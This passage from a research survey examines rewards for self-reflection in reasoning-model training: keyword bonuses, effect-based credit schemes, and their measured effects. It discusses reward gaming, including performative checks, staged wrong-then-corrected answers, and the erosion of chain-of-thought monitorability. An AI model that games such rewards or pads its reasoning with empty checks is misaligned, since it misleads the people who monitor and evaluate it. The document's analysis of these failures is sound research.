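| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 21 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 30 |

Reflection added 1.5 to 3.5 points of accuracy and used 15% to 41% of the tokens. Kang and colleagues report a token share of 16.8% to 47.8%, which doesn't match their averages.

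Even the small gain may be overstated. Averaged over the eight models, it was about 6 points on OlympiadBench and 3.8 on MATH-500, but only 0.6 on AIME 2024. AIME answers are whole numbers, while the other two sets include fractions, intervals and lists of solutions, which are harder to extract correctly. If the extractor copied only part of a correct first answer, the program would mark it wrong, and the later reflection would seem to have fixed it. Human annotators accepted only about 94% of the 426 candidates they examined, so extraction errors are frequent enough to matter.

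Kang and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which a small detector stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and responses became 30% shorter. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the loss was roughly half the gap between first and final answers, which fits the suspicion about extraction. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, although the gap was only 0.4. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model at a line that wasn't an answer. Either way, reflection after the first answer seems to add a few points of accuracy at most.

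Six of the eight models also stated more candidate answers per response on easier problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, stated 6.9 on MATH-500 and 4.3 on the much harder AIME 2024. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that Deng and colleagues trained with a density floor. Qwen3-8B wrote fewer tokens after its first answer on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024 (about 2,300 versus 3,700), but they made up 48% of the response on MATH-500 and only 26% on AIME. A marker bonus acts most strongly on easy questions, so it would add checks where the model already makes the most.

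Reinforcement learning also did little to improve the checking. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

Confirmatory reflection may still be useful as training material. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on solutions by Qwen3-8B, cut off after one to six candidate answers, with the total number of training tokens held constant. Training on solutions with six candidates led to accuracy about 4 points higher than training on solutions with one, and nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. They think repeated reflection exposes a model to several approaches to the same problem. A marker bonus wouldn't necessarily have this benefit, because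 it rewards the model's own text, which may not contain a second approach. Kang and colleagues also compared training sets in which reflection corrected a mistake in anywhere from none to all of the solutions. The models trained on more corrections became no better at correcting their own mistakes.

### Checks along the way

A model can also check a step before it has any answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied these checks by having GPT-5 label each line of four models' reasoning. A line counted as reflective only if it explicitly referred to the model's own reasoning, as in "I should check". Often about a third or more of the lines were reflective, and the share was highest on MATH-500, the easiest set. GPT-5 then separated rechecks, which test an existing result, from rethinks, which change the approach.

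About 85% to 95% of the rechecks were confirmatory, meaning that they repaired nothing. They did not necessarily verify a correct result, because GPT-5 was instructed to treat a check as unsuccessful if it missed a real error, tested the wrong thing or introduced a new mistake.

A human annotator labelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5's labels on 88.7% of them. The annotator judged that 54 of 482 rechecks, about one in nine, corrected an error. GPT-5 put the share at about 30% in a separate collection of rechecks from older contest problems. The rate evidently depends on the problems or on the method of collecting the checks.

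Long and colleagues then used a small classifier to detect when a model was starting a recheck. Each time, their program inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Blocking every recheck this way made responses 11% to 13% shorter on average and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points across three models.

Selective blocking worked better. The program looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection and blocked the new one only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. This made responses 8% to 9% shorter and changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. The saving of "up to 20.3%" in the paper's abstract comes from blocking every recheck on MATH-500; selective blocking saved at most 16.8%.

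So a model can skip many of its rechecks, but not all of them, with little effect on its answers. Whether a recheck is useful depends on the kind of step it tests, which a keyword count doesn't measure.

### Reflections that spoil a right answer

Some extra checks lead the model to a wrong answer. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of STILL-3-Zero-32B. The team found what it calls "Oops Moments", in which the model has reached a correct result or is on the right path, but then starts an unnecessary reflection and ends with a wrong answer. In one example, the model writes "Wait, let me double check", introduces a condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs that isn't in the problem, and wrongly answers 15.

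Yang (2026) reports, in slides for a talk at Peking University, that Oops Moments occurred in nearly 3% of responses in *FIPO*, while reflections led to a real correction in about 1%. If reflection changed nothing else, it would have lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

The two groups studied different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the gains that Kang and colleagues measured. Kang and colleagues tested finished reasoning models and compared complete answers. Qwen Pilot examined a base model during training, used language models as judges, and also counted cases where the model was merely on the right path. The slides give only overall rates, so they don't show whether the harm faded as training went on. The result is still a warning against adding a keyword bonus to a base model, because the bonus rewards "Wait, let me double check" even when the reflection spoils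 a right answer.

The position of a reflection also seems to matter. *FoE* (2026) reports that models reflected less often, less completely and less deeply in later solutions to a problem than in their first. When the researchers inserted a prompt pointing out an error, models working on a later solution mostly pretended to correct it or refused. The paper recommends encouraging reflection within the first solution, where it is more likely to work.

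### When a check is worth its tokens

A check that confirms the answer may still have been worth making, because nobody could know the result beforehand. Let $e$ be the chance that the answer is wrong before the check, $d$ the chance that the check finds and corrects an error if there is one, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm that turns a right answer into a wrong one. The expected change in accuracy is

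$$\Delta = e\,d - (1 - e)\,f$$

Suppose a check corrects a wrong answer 40% of the time ($d$) and spoils a right answer 1% of the time ($f$). If the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the check corrects an error in 4% of cases and spoils a right answer in 0.9%, so accuracy rises by 3.1 points. The answer stays the same in about 95% of cases. Even useful checks can therefore be expected to confirm most answers, so a high share of confirmatory checks doesn't by itself show that the checks are wasted.

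| Chance of error before the check | Change in accuracy (points) | Answer unchanged (%) | Tokens per extra right answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | −0.2 | 98 | No gain |
| 10% | +3.1 | 95 | 9,700 |
| 40% | +15.4 | 83 | 1,900 |

The check improves accuracy only when the chance of error is above about 2.4%. Below that, false alarms outnumber corrections. A developer willing to use at most 5,000 tokens per extra right answer would want the check only when the chance of error is above about 17%.

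Each check that passes also makes the next one less valuable. After one confirmation, the chance of error falls from 10% to 6.3%. After three it is about 2.4%, so a fourth check no longer helps, even if the checks are independent. Real rechecks are rarely independent, since a model that repeats a derivation tends to repeat its mistakes. A purely performative check has a $d$ of 0 and only uses up tokens. The STILL-3 bonus still rewards the word "verify" in each of these checks, up to its cap.

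The 40% detection rate is also generous. In the small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, a right answer followed a wrong candidate answer only about 4% to 6% of the time. With a detection rate of 5% and the same false-alarm rate, a check raises accuracy only if the chance of error is above about 17%. On easy problems, many reflections after the first answer would not meet this condition.

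### Signs of gaming during a run

Developers can look for gaming by tracking several measurements at each checkpoint, ideally comparing them with a matching run without the bonus. The clearest sign is marker density rising while accuracy on held-out problems, the gain from first to final answer, and the completion ratio stay flat or fall. Each of these measurements can miss some gaming.

| Measurement | Suspicious change | What it misses |
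|---|---|---|
| Marker density | Rises | Synonyms outside the list, and added rechecks that lengthen the response in proportion |
| Held-out accuracy | Flat or falling | Empty checks in a model whose working is improving for other reasons |
| First-to-final gain | Flat or falling | Checks made before the first answer |
| Completion ratio | Falls | Padding that fits within the length limit |

No single row is enough to show gaming, because marker density can rise when a model starts to check more carefully, and the completion ratio can fall when it attempts longer solutions. Response length is also an unreliable warning sign. Under FIPO, a training algorithm from Qwen Pilot, responses grew past 10,000 tokens, while an earlier method levelled off at around 4,000. The longer responses were also more accurate, and The Decoder reports a rise from 38% to 43% on AIME 2025.

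The first-to-final gain can shrink because first answers improve, since a model that starts out 97% right has at most 3 percentage points left to gain. Developers can avoid this confusion by separately tracking how often wrong first answers become right and how often right ones become wrong. The gain can also rise because the model learns to begin with a mistake and then correct it.

The gain is also small, so measuring it takes a lot of data. If answers change on 5% of 500 problems, the standard error of the gain is about 1 percentage point, and a true gain of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from none. With 5,000 problems, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points.

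Blocking rechecks, as Long and colleagues did, is a more direct test. Suppose a model makes twice as many rechecks late in training as early on. If blocking them all lowers accuracy by 2 points at both stages, the additional rechecks probably contribute little. Some training recipes include a similar measurement in the reward.

Published accounts of runs with marker bonuses rarely include enough of these figures, and the reward curve can't replace them, as with Verma's search agent.

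### What checking language is still evidence of

A bonus also changes what a reader can learn from the reasoning. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and writes "I verified this" in 60% of its right responses but only 30% of its wrong ones. A response with the phrase is then about 89% likely to be right. If a bonus makes the phrase appear in 95% of both right and wrong responses, that figure falls to 80%, and the phrase no longer helps a reader judge whether a response is right. An accuracy curve would not show this loss, because the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

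The word "wait" loses meaning in a similar way. Long and colleagues treat a recheck as a sign that the model is uncertain about a step. After training with a bonus, "wait" may only mark a place where the word was easy to insert, so a reader who used it to find weak steps would look in the wrong places.

The content of a check is still useful if readers can test it. For example, they can redo a substitution, whatever reward led the model to write it. A log of a program's output is also still useful. But readers can no longer trust a bare report that a check took place, or the impression of care that many such reports give.

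Another reason to protect this evidence is that developers read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour as well as mistakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in training could easily weaken monitorability.

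OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026 that address one such risk. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company said automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. A bonus for reflection keywords in that reasoning can't meet this standard, because a program has to read the text to count the words. Hiding the reasoning from graders would remove the direct incentive to write "verify".

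## Crediting a check by its effect on the answer

A keyword count gives the same score to a check that fixes an error and a check that changes nothing. Long and colleagues told the two apart by blocking rechecks and seeing whether accuracy fell. Several groups have built a similar comparison into the reward. This is effect-based credit, which rewards a check according to its effect on the answer or the answer's probability. The designs differ mainly in how they measure that effect. Some score answers before and after a check, some delete the check, some follow an answer's probability through the reasoning, and some have a language model judge it.

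### Scoring the answer before and after

*SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to write a first solution, then a reflection inside tags, then a second solution. A program compares both solutions with the reference answer. The first solution earns 0.5 if it is right, and an effect term depends on how the two solutions compare.

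| First solution → second solution | Reward for the first | Effect term | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right → right | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right → wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The response can also earn 0.5 for putting its reasoning in the required format, 0.25 for the reflection tags and up to 0.1 for its length.

The effect term looks like a special payment for corrections, but it isn't quite that. Let $F$ be 1 if the first solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S$ be the same for the second. The four values in the table then follow from

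$$\text{effect} = 0.5\,S - 0.25\,F, \qquad \text{sum} = 0.25\,F + 0.5\,S$$

A right second answer earns 0.5 more than a wrong one, whether or not the first answer was right. A right first answer adds 0.25, so the reward is equivalent to scoring the two answers separately and giving the second twice the weight. A model that stages an error, writing a wrong first answer in order to correct it, therefore loses 0.25.

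A second solution that copies a correct first one earns the same +0.25 as a careful recheck. The check in the earlier example corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones. If the first answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, this check makes a correct second answer 3.1 percentage points more likely than copying does, which adds only about 0.016 to the expected reward. The tags alone earn 0.25, although this reward cancels out once every response in the group has them.

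The length term is

$$f = \left(\exp\left(-\frac{|L - T_{\text{target}}|}{T_{\max} - T_{\text{target}}}\right)\right)^2$$

where $L$ is the length of the whole response, the target is twice the length of the first solution, and $T_{\max}$ is 2.5 times that length. The result counts with a weight of 0.1. For a first solution of 400 tokens, $f$ is about 0.02 if the model stops there, 1 at 800 tokens and 0.14 at 1,000. Wan and colleagues present the term as a reward for brevity. That is true above 800 tokens, but below 800 it rewards the model for writing more.

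Before the reinforcement learning, the group fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples, in which about 70% of the first solutions were wrong. A stronger model, o4-mini, wrote the reflections in these examples with access to the correct answers. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five tests: four standard image-and-text benchmarks and a set of physics questions.

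| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Original model | 44.4 |
| Reflection fine-tuning only | 46.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 49.8 |
| GRPO with two rounds of thinking | 50.3 |
| SRPO without reflection fine-tuning | 51.2 |
| SRPO without the effect term | 52.0 |
| SRPO without the length term | 53.1 |
| Full SRPO | 53.5 |

Full SRPO beats plain GRPO by 3.7 points, and 2.2 of those points remain without the effect term. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else, such as the fine-tuning, the three-part format or the reward for tags. The other 1.5 points are also hard to credit to the comparison between the two answers. The accuracy reward scores only the first solution, so a model trained without the effect term gets no reward for a correct second answer. A plain reward for the second answer might have recovered the same 1.5 points.

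The ablation also lacks a run with reflection fine-tuning followed by plain GRPO, which would show how much the reflection rewards add as a whole. The closest substitute is a run in which the model thinks twice without a reflection in between, and a similar reward compares the two rounds. It reached 50.3%. If that run also skipped the reflection fine-tuning, which seems likely, it should be compared with the 51.2% that SRPO reached without that fine-tuning, a gap of only 0.9 points.

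### Rewarding the reflection alone

A second solution can be better than the first simply because it is another attempt. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) addressed this by comparing several reflections on the same failure. When the model failed a task, they prompted it to explain briefly what went wrong, then had it try again with the explanation in its context. If the retry succeeded, they rewarded the reflection. They set the advantage of all other tokens to 0, including those of the successful answer, so that the model would learn to reflect in general instead of learning the task.

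Every reflection gets one retry, so the retry itself gives no reflection a lasting advantage. If the retry would succeed 20% of the time whatever the model wrote, some reflections would still get credit by luck, but that luck doesn't depend on the wording and should average out over many failures.

Bensal and colleagues tested the method on function calling, where the model chooses a software tool and fills in its parameters, and on Countdown, where it combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The table shows accuracy on the first try and the share of first-try failures that were corrected by a reflection and retry. That share is calculated from the paper's figures.

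| Task and model | First try, before training (%) | First try, after (%) | Failures corrected, before (%) | Failures corrected, after (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Function calling, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6 | 48.6 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| Function calling, Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 72.2 | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| Function calling, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 68.7 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 34.9 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
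| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 41.6 | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Countdown, Palmyra 1.7B | 26.8 | 33.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The share of corrected failures rose in all ten combinations of task and model that the paper reports, though sometimes only slightly. The paper includes no retries without a reflection, so part of each figure may come from the second attempt alone.

The larger effect was on the first try, which earned no reward. Across the four function-calling models, first-try accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 points, while the gain from a reflection and retry grew from 3.5 to 4.7 points. On Countdown, first-try accuracy rose by 12.3 points, and the gain from the retry grew from 4.8 to 8.6. Bensal and colleagues suggest that better reflections improve the model's reasoning in general. A narrower explanation is that a model trained to describe its usual mistakes on a task also learns how the task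 works. Qwen2-1.5B's errors fit this explanation. After training, it chose the wrong tool in 21.3% of cases instead of 33.9% and made fewer format errors, but filled in the parameters wrongly exactly as often as before. Scores on general tests barely changed, which also suggests the improvement was specific to the task.

Judging by the example that Bensal and colleagues print, the reflections became shorter and clearer even though the reward had no length term. This is some evidence that rewarding results doesn't lengthen text the way a keyword bonus can. However, the prompt asked for a short explanation, and the model wrote a reflection only after a program had found its answer wrong, so the setup didn't test whether it would check unprompted.

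### Deleting the text after the answer

Besides their keyword reward, Deng and colleagues tried a method that measures the value of later checks by removing them. It trains on each response twice, once as the model wrote it and once without whatever followed the first correct answer. A small labelling model marks whether each piece of the thinking contains the correct answer. A program cuts everything after the first piece that does, and the model being trained writes a new ending. The original and shortened responses form one group for the update.

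Let $a$ be the advantage of the original response and $a'$ that of the shortened one. The two share all the working up to the first correct answer, so over both copies that working gets an average advantage of $(a + a')/2$. The deleted text occurs only in the original, and its advantage is

$$a = \frac{a + a'}{2} - \frac{a' - a}{2}$$

Compared with the shared working, the deleted text gets a penalty of $(a' - a)/2$ and the new ending gets a bonus of the same size.

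Suppose the original response has 2,000 tokens, the shortened one has 1,200, and both are right. If they were the whole group, the length reward would bring their totals to 1 and 2, and their advantages would be −1 and +1. The shared working would have an average advantage of 0, while the deleted rechecks would get −1. An ordinary length reward penalizes every token of a long response, including the working that produced the answer. This method targets the rechecks, but the effects on the shared working cancel exactly only if all tokens count equally. The original GRPO loss divides by length, so it would also slightly reinforce the shared working, which makes up more of the shorter response.

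Deng and colleagues drop the shortened response if the cut turned a right answer into a wrong one, because training on it would reward the deleted text. They also drop it if both versions are wrong, since the model may then need to think longer. A recheck after the first correct answer can therefore avoid the penalty but can't earn a bonus. A deletion that changes the answer counts only when the original later replaces a right answer with a wrong one and the shortened version keeps the right one. The deleted text then gets a larger penalty, since the shortened response also earns the accuracy reward.

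The table compares versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with results averaged over the five test sets that Deng and colleagues used throughout. A dash means the paper gives no marker density.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) | Tokens used (% of original) | Tokens between markers | Same, GSM8K only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 80.39 | 100 | 98 | 105 |
| Earlier length reward | 76.88 | 57.23 | 255 | 814 |
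| Same, with eight samples per question | 76.48 | 56.10 | — | — |
| Earlier length reward + deletion | 79.48 | 52.27 | 130 | 195 |
| Refined length reward + density floor | 82.13 | 71.77 | 110 | 142 |
| Same + deletion | 80.74 | 63.51 | 117 | 151 |

Adding deletion to the earlier length reward raised accuracy by 2.6 points and shortened responses further. Doubling the number of ordinary samples didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come from having more data. Accuracy dropped sharply early in training and then recovered. After about 1,000 steps, the model was more accurate and gave shorter responses than the one trained with only the length reward.

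A method that penalizes rechecks also left the model with more markers than the length reward alone did, at about four times the density on grade-school problems. Deng and colleagues think the targeted penalty spares useful reflection. Once the model can earn the length reward by stopping soon after its answer, training puts less pressure on it to cut checks from the working before that answer. That run did not reward keywords, so the density is better evidence of a real habit than it would be under a marker bonus.

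The method did less well when combined with the density floor, where it saved tokens but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Deng and colleagues think the two conflict, because the floor encourages any kind of reflection and deletion discourages one kind.

### Following the answer's probability

Both answers have to be complete before a program can score them as right or wrong. The probability of an answer can move at any step of the reasoning, so it allows credit for a check in the middle of a solution. It also works for tasks that have no single right answer, which is why *OPERA* uses it for creative writing. The reward requires a reference response, such as a good story written for the same prompt. After each step of the model's thinking, a program measures how probable the model now finds that reference:

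$$R_{\text{raw}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} K_j \,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\log P_j > \log P_{j-1}\right], \qquad R_{\text{self}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{raw}}}{2}\right)$$

$P_j$ is the probability of the reference after the first $j$ steps, and $K_j$ is 1 if step $j$ contains a listed keyword such as "wait" or "but". The bracketed term is 1 if the probability rose and 0 otherwise. The paper's equation leaves out $K_j$, but the accompanying text requires a keyword.

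The hyperbolic tangent reduces the reward for each additional credited step. One credited step earns 0.46, two earn 0.76 and four earn 0.96, so a fifth adds almost nothing. A step that makes the reference slightly more probable counts as much as one that settles the plot, because the researchers didn't want large swings in probability to dominate the reward.

This score makes up 70% of the reward for writing tasks. The other 30% is a ranking, measured as the share of other responses in the group that leave the reference less probable at the end. The ranking keeps small differences in the first score from deciding an update alone, as they would in an otherwise uniform group. In a group of 16 with equal keyword scores, going from four credited steps to six would raise a response's advantage by only about 0.24. For mathematics problems in the same training run, the reward depends only on whether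 the answer is right.

The ablation for Qwen3-8B shows what each part adds. Language models acted as judges on all four writing tests.

| Training | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, heuristic generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.70 | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
| Credited keyword steps only | 33.69 | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |
| Ranking only | 38.92 | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
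| Both | 38.91 | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |

When the credit for keyword steps was used alone, the model scored lower than it did with fine-tuning on two of the four tests. The paper warns that this credit can encourage superficial overthinking when no other part of the reward depends on the final response. Adding the credit to the ranking raised scores on three tests. The largest gain, 8.2 points, was on a test whose scores had standard deviations of about 10, so the smaller gains of 1.0 and 1.6 points may be more reliable.

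A similar measurement can use the model's own answer in place of a reference. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how probable the final answer was at that point. Their score, the causal importance of reasoning, is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k,\ p_T\big)$$

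where $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $p_k$ is the probability of the answer after the first $k$ of them, and $p_T$ is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 if they are equal and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1. A score near 0 means that the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

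Yu and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks. With an outcome reward, accuracy rose, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency, which measures whether a second model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question, fell on 17 tasks. On tasks where both scores ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. An outcome reward can therefore leave a model with reasoning that has little or no effect on its answers, even without a bonus for visible checking.

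To fix this, the group added both scores to the outcome reward. The combined reward matched the accuracy of the outcome reward alone, and the reasoning became both more important to the answer and more sufficient. The method needed no worked solutions from experts. This is promising for reasoning as a whole, but the score does not single out checks. If the answer's probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the last of 1,000 tokens, the score is about 1. If the model then spends another 1,000 tokens confirming the answer, the probability stays the same and the score, which is an average, falls to about 0.5, whether the confirmation was useful or empty.

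### A judge's opinion of the effect

The loosest form of effect-based credit leaves the comparison to a language model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, call their version RLERR. A strong model such as GPT-4o reads the whole response, finds the places where the model checks or criticizes itself, and gives one score from 0 to 10. It applies five principles, ranked from the most basic to the most advanced:

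1. Truthfulness: the reflection must judge the previous step correctly.
2. Constructiveness: it must offer a valid correction or a next step, not just a complaint.
3. Specificity: it must say where the error lies.
4. Substantiveness: it should test the result rigorously, for example by deriving a formula again.
5. Information gain: it should break a loop or open a new line of reasoning instead of restating the old one.

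A reflection that calls a correct step wrong, or approves a wrong one, scores at most 2, however long it is. Vague or repetitive reflections score 3 to 5, and those that find and fix an error score 6 to 8. Reflections that verify by a different method or offer an insight that simplifies the problem score highest.

The judge receives the question and the response but no reference answer. It must determine on its own whether each step was right, so on hard contest problems the first principle is only as reliable as the judge's mathematical ability. Tan and colleagues saw a judge's score climb while accuracy collapsed, even though their judge had a reference solution. RLERR guards against this by combining the score with an outcome reward, though the paper does not give the weights.

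Before this stage, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own critiques of its own solutions, keeping only the critiques that reached the right answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this fine-tuning raised average accuracy on four tests, three in mathematics and one in science, from 58.5% to 61.7%. Reinforcement learning with RLERR then raised it to 65.1%. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a smaller reasoning model, accuracy went from 47.2% to 47.3% after fine-tuning and to 50.7% after reinforcement learning.

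To isolate the effect of the reflection score, the group trained the smaller model with each reward alone. Both runs levelled off at about 42% to 44% on AIME 2024, while the run with both rewards peaked near 49%. But the main results list the finished model at 44.2% on the same test, close to what the single rewards reached, so the advantage of combining them may depend on the choice of checkpoint.

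Wang and colleagues also report that the effective reflection ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.54 in the 7-billion-parameter model. This ratio is the share of all reflection keywords that occur in correct responses, so every "wait" in a correct response counts as effective, even if the word led to nothing. The ratio also depends partly on accuracy. If all responses contained the same number of keywords, it would equal the accuracy.

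In a more direct test, the models tried to correct another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Seven of those answers were right at the start. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model fixed one answer and spoiled two. After the fine-tuning on critiques it fixed four and spoiled one, and after RLERR it fixed nine and spoiled one, which left 15 right. The trained model solves about 19 of these problems from scratch, so it may be re-solving them instead of finding the errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model solves about 17 on its own but ended with only six right answers as a critic.

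### What the comparisons cost and what confirming earns

The designs need different amounts of extra work and different kinds of reference material. They also differ in how they treat a check that confirms a right result, and together they cover almost every possible treatment.

| Reward | Extra work in training | Reference answer | Check that confirms a right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO | A reflection and second solution in every response | Needed | Earns 0.25, as does a copy |
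| Reflect, Retry, Reward | A retry for every reflection | Needed only if a program can't test the answer | Never occurs |
| Deletion after the first correct answer | A labelling model and a new ending for each response | Needed for the accuracy reward | Gets a penalty |
| OPERA | Scoring the reference after every step | Needed in full | Earns credit if it has a keyword and the probability rises |
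| Causal importance | Finding the answer's probability after every token | Needed only for the outcome reward | Lowers the average |
| RLERR | A call to a strong model for every response | Needed only for the outcome reward | Scores highest if it uses a new method |

Deng and colleagues give the clearest account of the computation required. Training took 120 hours with deletion and 80 without it, although doubling the ordinary samples took 110 hours and brought no improvement. They also had to train the labelling model, because an untrained one of the same size returned the wrong number of labels in 17% of cases. For RLERR, each training step covers 64 problems with eight responses each, so the judge has to read 512 long responses per step, whereas counting keywords requires neither a judge nor a labelling model.

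The need for a reference answer is a smaller obstacle in mathematics, where the outcome reward requires one anyway. Countdown doesn't need one, because a program can evaluate the model's equation. OPERA's requirement is the most demanding because its score depends on one particular text. A reflection that leads to a different but equally good story earns nothing.

Confirmatory checks are the hardest case for all of these designs, because they leave the answer unchanged whether or not they tested anything. Only RLERR is designed to distinguish checks that tested something from those that didn't, but none of the score ranges in its rubric is a good fit for a truthful check that repeats the same method and finds no error.

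Penalizing every confirmation can also discourage useful checks. As with the length reward alone, a check has to improve the answer enough to make up for its length, which is hardest on easy problems. Deng and colleagues report results consistent with this. After training with the earlier length reward and deletion, the model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.2% on GSM8K, but by only 0.4 points on AIME 2024.

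## How effect-based rewards can be gamed

A model can earn a bonus for correcting an answer only if the answer was wrong. If the bonus is large enough, training can therefore favour staged errors, where the model gives a wrong first answer and then corrects it. The model doesn't have to plan this. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a response that corrects a wrong first answer scores well, that wrong answer becomes more likely too. The final answers stay right, so the usual accuracy curve wouldn't show the problem.

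### When a staged error pays

Suppose a right first answer earns $a$, keeping it earns a further $k$, and correcting a wrong one earns $c$. A model that can solve the problem earns $a + k$ if it answers correctly and stands by its answer, and $c$ if it gives a wrong answer first. A staged error pays when

$$c > a + k$$

In SRPO, $a$ is 0.5, $k$ is 0.25 and $c$ is 0.5, so staging an error loses 0.25. This doesn't depend on how likely the model is to be right, because both routes earn 0 if the final answer is wrong.

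The protection comes from rewarding a correct first answer. Without that reward, a response that is right both times would earn only 0.25, while one that stages an error and then corrects it would earn 0.5. Suppose four responses all end with the right answer, but one starts with a wrong one. Their rewards would be 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the response with the error would get an advantage of +1.73. Because GRPO rescales the rewards, even a gap of 0.01 would give it the same advantage.

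SRPO's fine-tuning stage, which comes before reinforcement learning, may also teach the model to give wrong first answers. Most of the fine-tuning examples start with a wrong solution, and the loss function Wan and colleagues give covers the whole sequence, so the model also learns to reproduce the mistakes. Leaving the first response out of the loss would avoid this. It isn't clear whether fine-tuning made wrong first answers more common, because their accuracy figures don't separate first answers from second ones.

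### A report of staged errors

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) write in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that the staged-error exploit has occurred in their codebase. They cite no run or figure, so their statement is evidence that the exploit can happen, but not of how often or under which reward.

The two researchers, who work at Microsoft Research, train a model to decide whether an objection to its answer is sound. In their method, Self-Disagreement, the model first answers a question. In a separate context, without the reference answer, it then argues against that answer. Finally, it returns to the original conversation, judges whether the challenger's answer is right and gives its own final answer. The reward is

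$$R = \beta S + 0.4V + F - 0.5K - 0.5B$$

$F$, $S$ and $V$ are 1 if the first answer, the final answer and the verdict on the challenger, respectively, are correct. $K$ is 1 if the model gives up a correct answer, and $B$ is 1 if it rejects a correct challenge and ends up wrong. $\beta$ is 2 when the first answer and the challenger's answer are both wrong, and 1 otherwise. If the first answer or the verdict is unreadable, the whole reward becomes −0.75.

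The doubled $\beta$ is meant to reward finding an answer that neither side had, but it also increases the reward for a staged error. The table compares this reward with SRPO and two others that Abbasloo and Cheng tried. It covers cases where the final answer and any verdict are both right.

| Reward | Right first answer, kept | Wrong first answer, corrected | Gain from staging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
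| SRPO | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| SRPO, first answer unpaid | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| SRPO, no bonus for keeping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-Disagreement, challenger right | 2.4 | 1.4 | −1 |
| Self-Disagreement, challenger wrong | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Alternative version, challenger wrong | 1.9 | 2.7 | +0.8 |
| SCoRe, second stage | 2 | 11 | +9 |

Under the main reward, a staged error earns at most as much as a right first answer. During training, the challenger was right in 38% of exchanges where the first answer was wrong. If that rate also held for staged errors, they would earn about 2.0 on average, compared with 2.4 for a right first answer.

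The alternative version halves the reward for the first answer and adds 0.3 for a correction that the model makes itself. Staging clearly earns more reward under this version when the challenger is also wrong, but the model showed no sign of it. After 150 steps, it gave 231 right first answers to 327 held-out questions, one fewer than under the main reward. This was a single run, but a plausible explanation is that the model made too few of these corrections for the reward to reinforce them. When both sides were wrong, models based on Qwen3-8B rarely found the right answer, doing so only 4.3% of the time even after training with the main reward.

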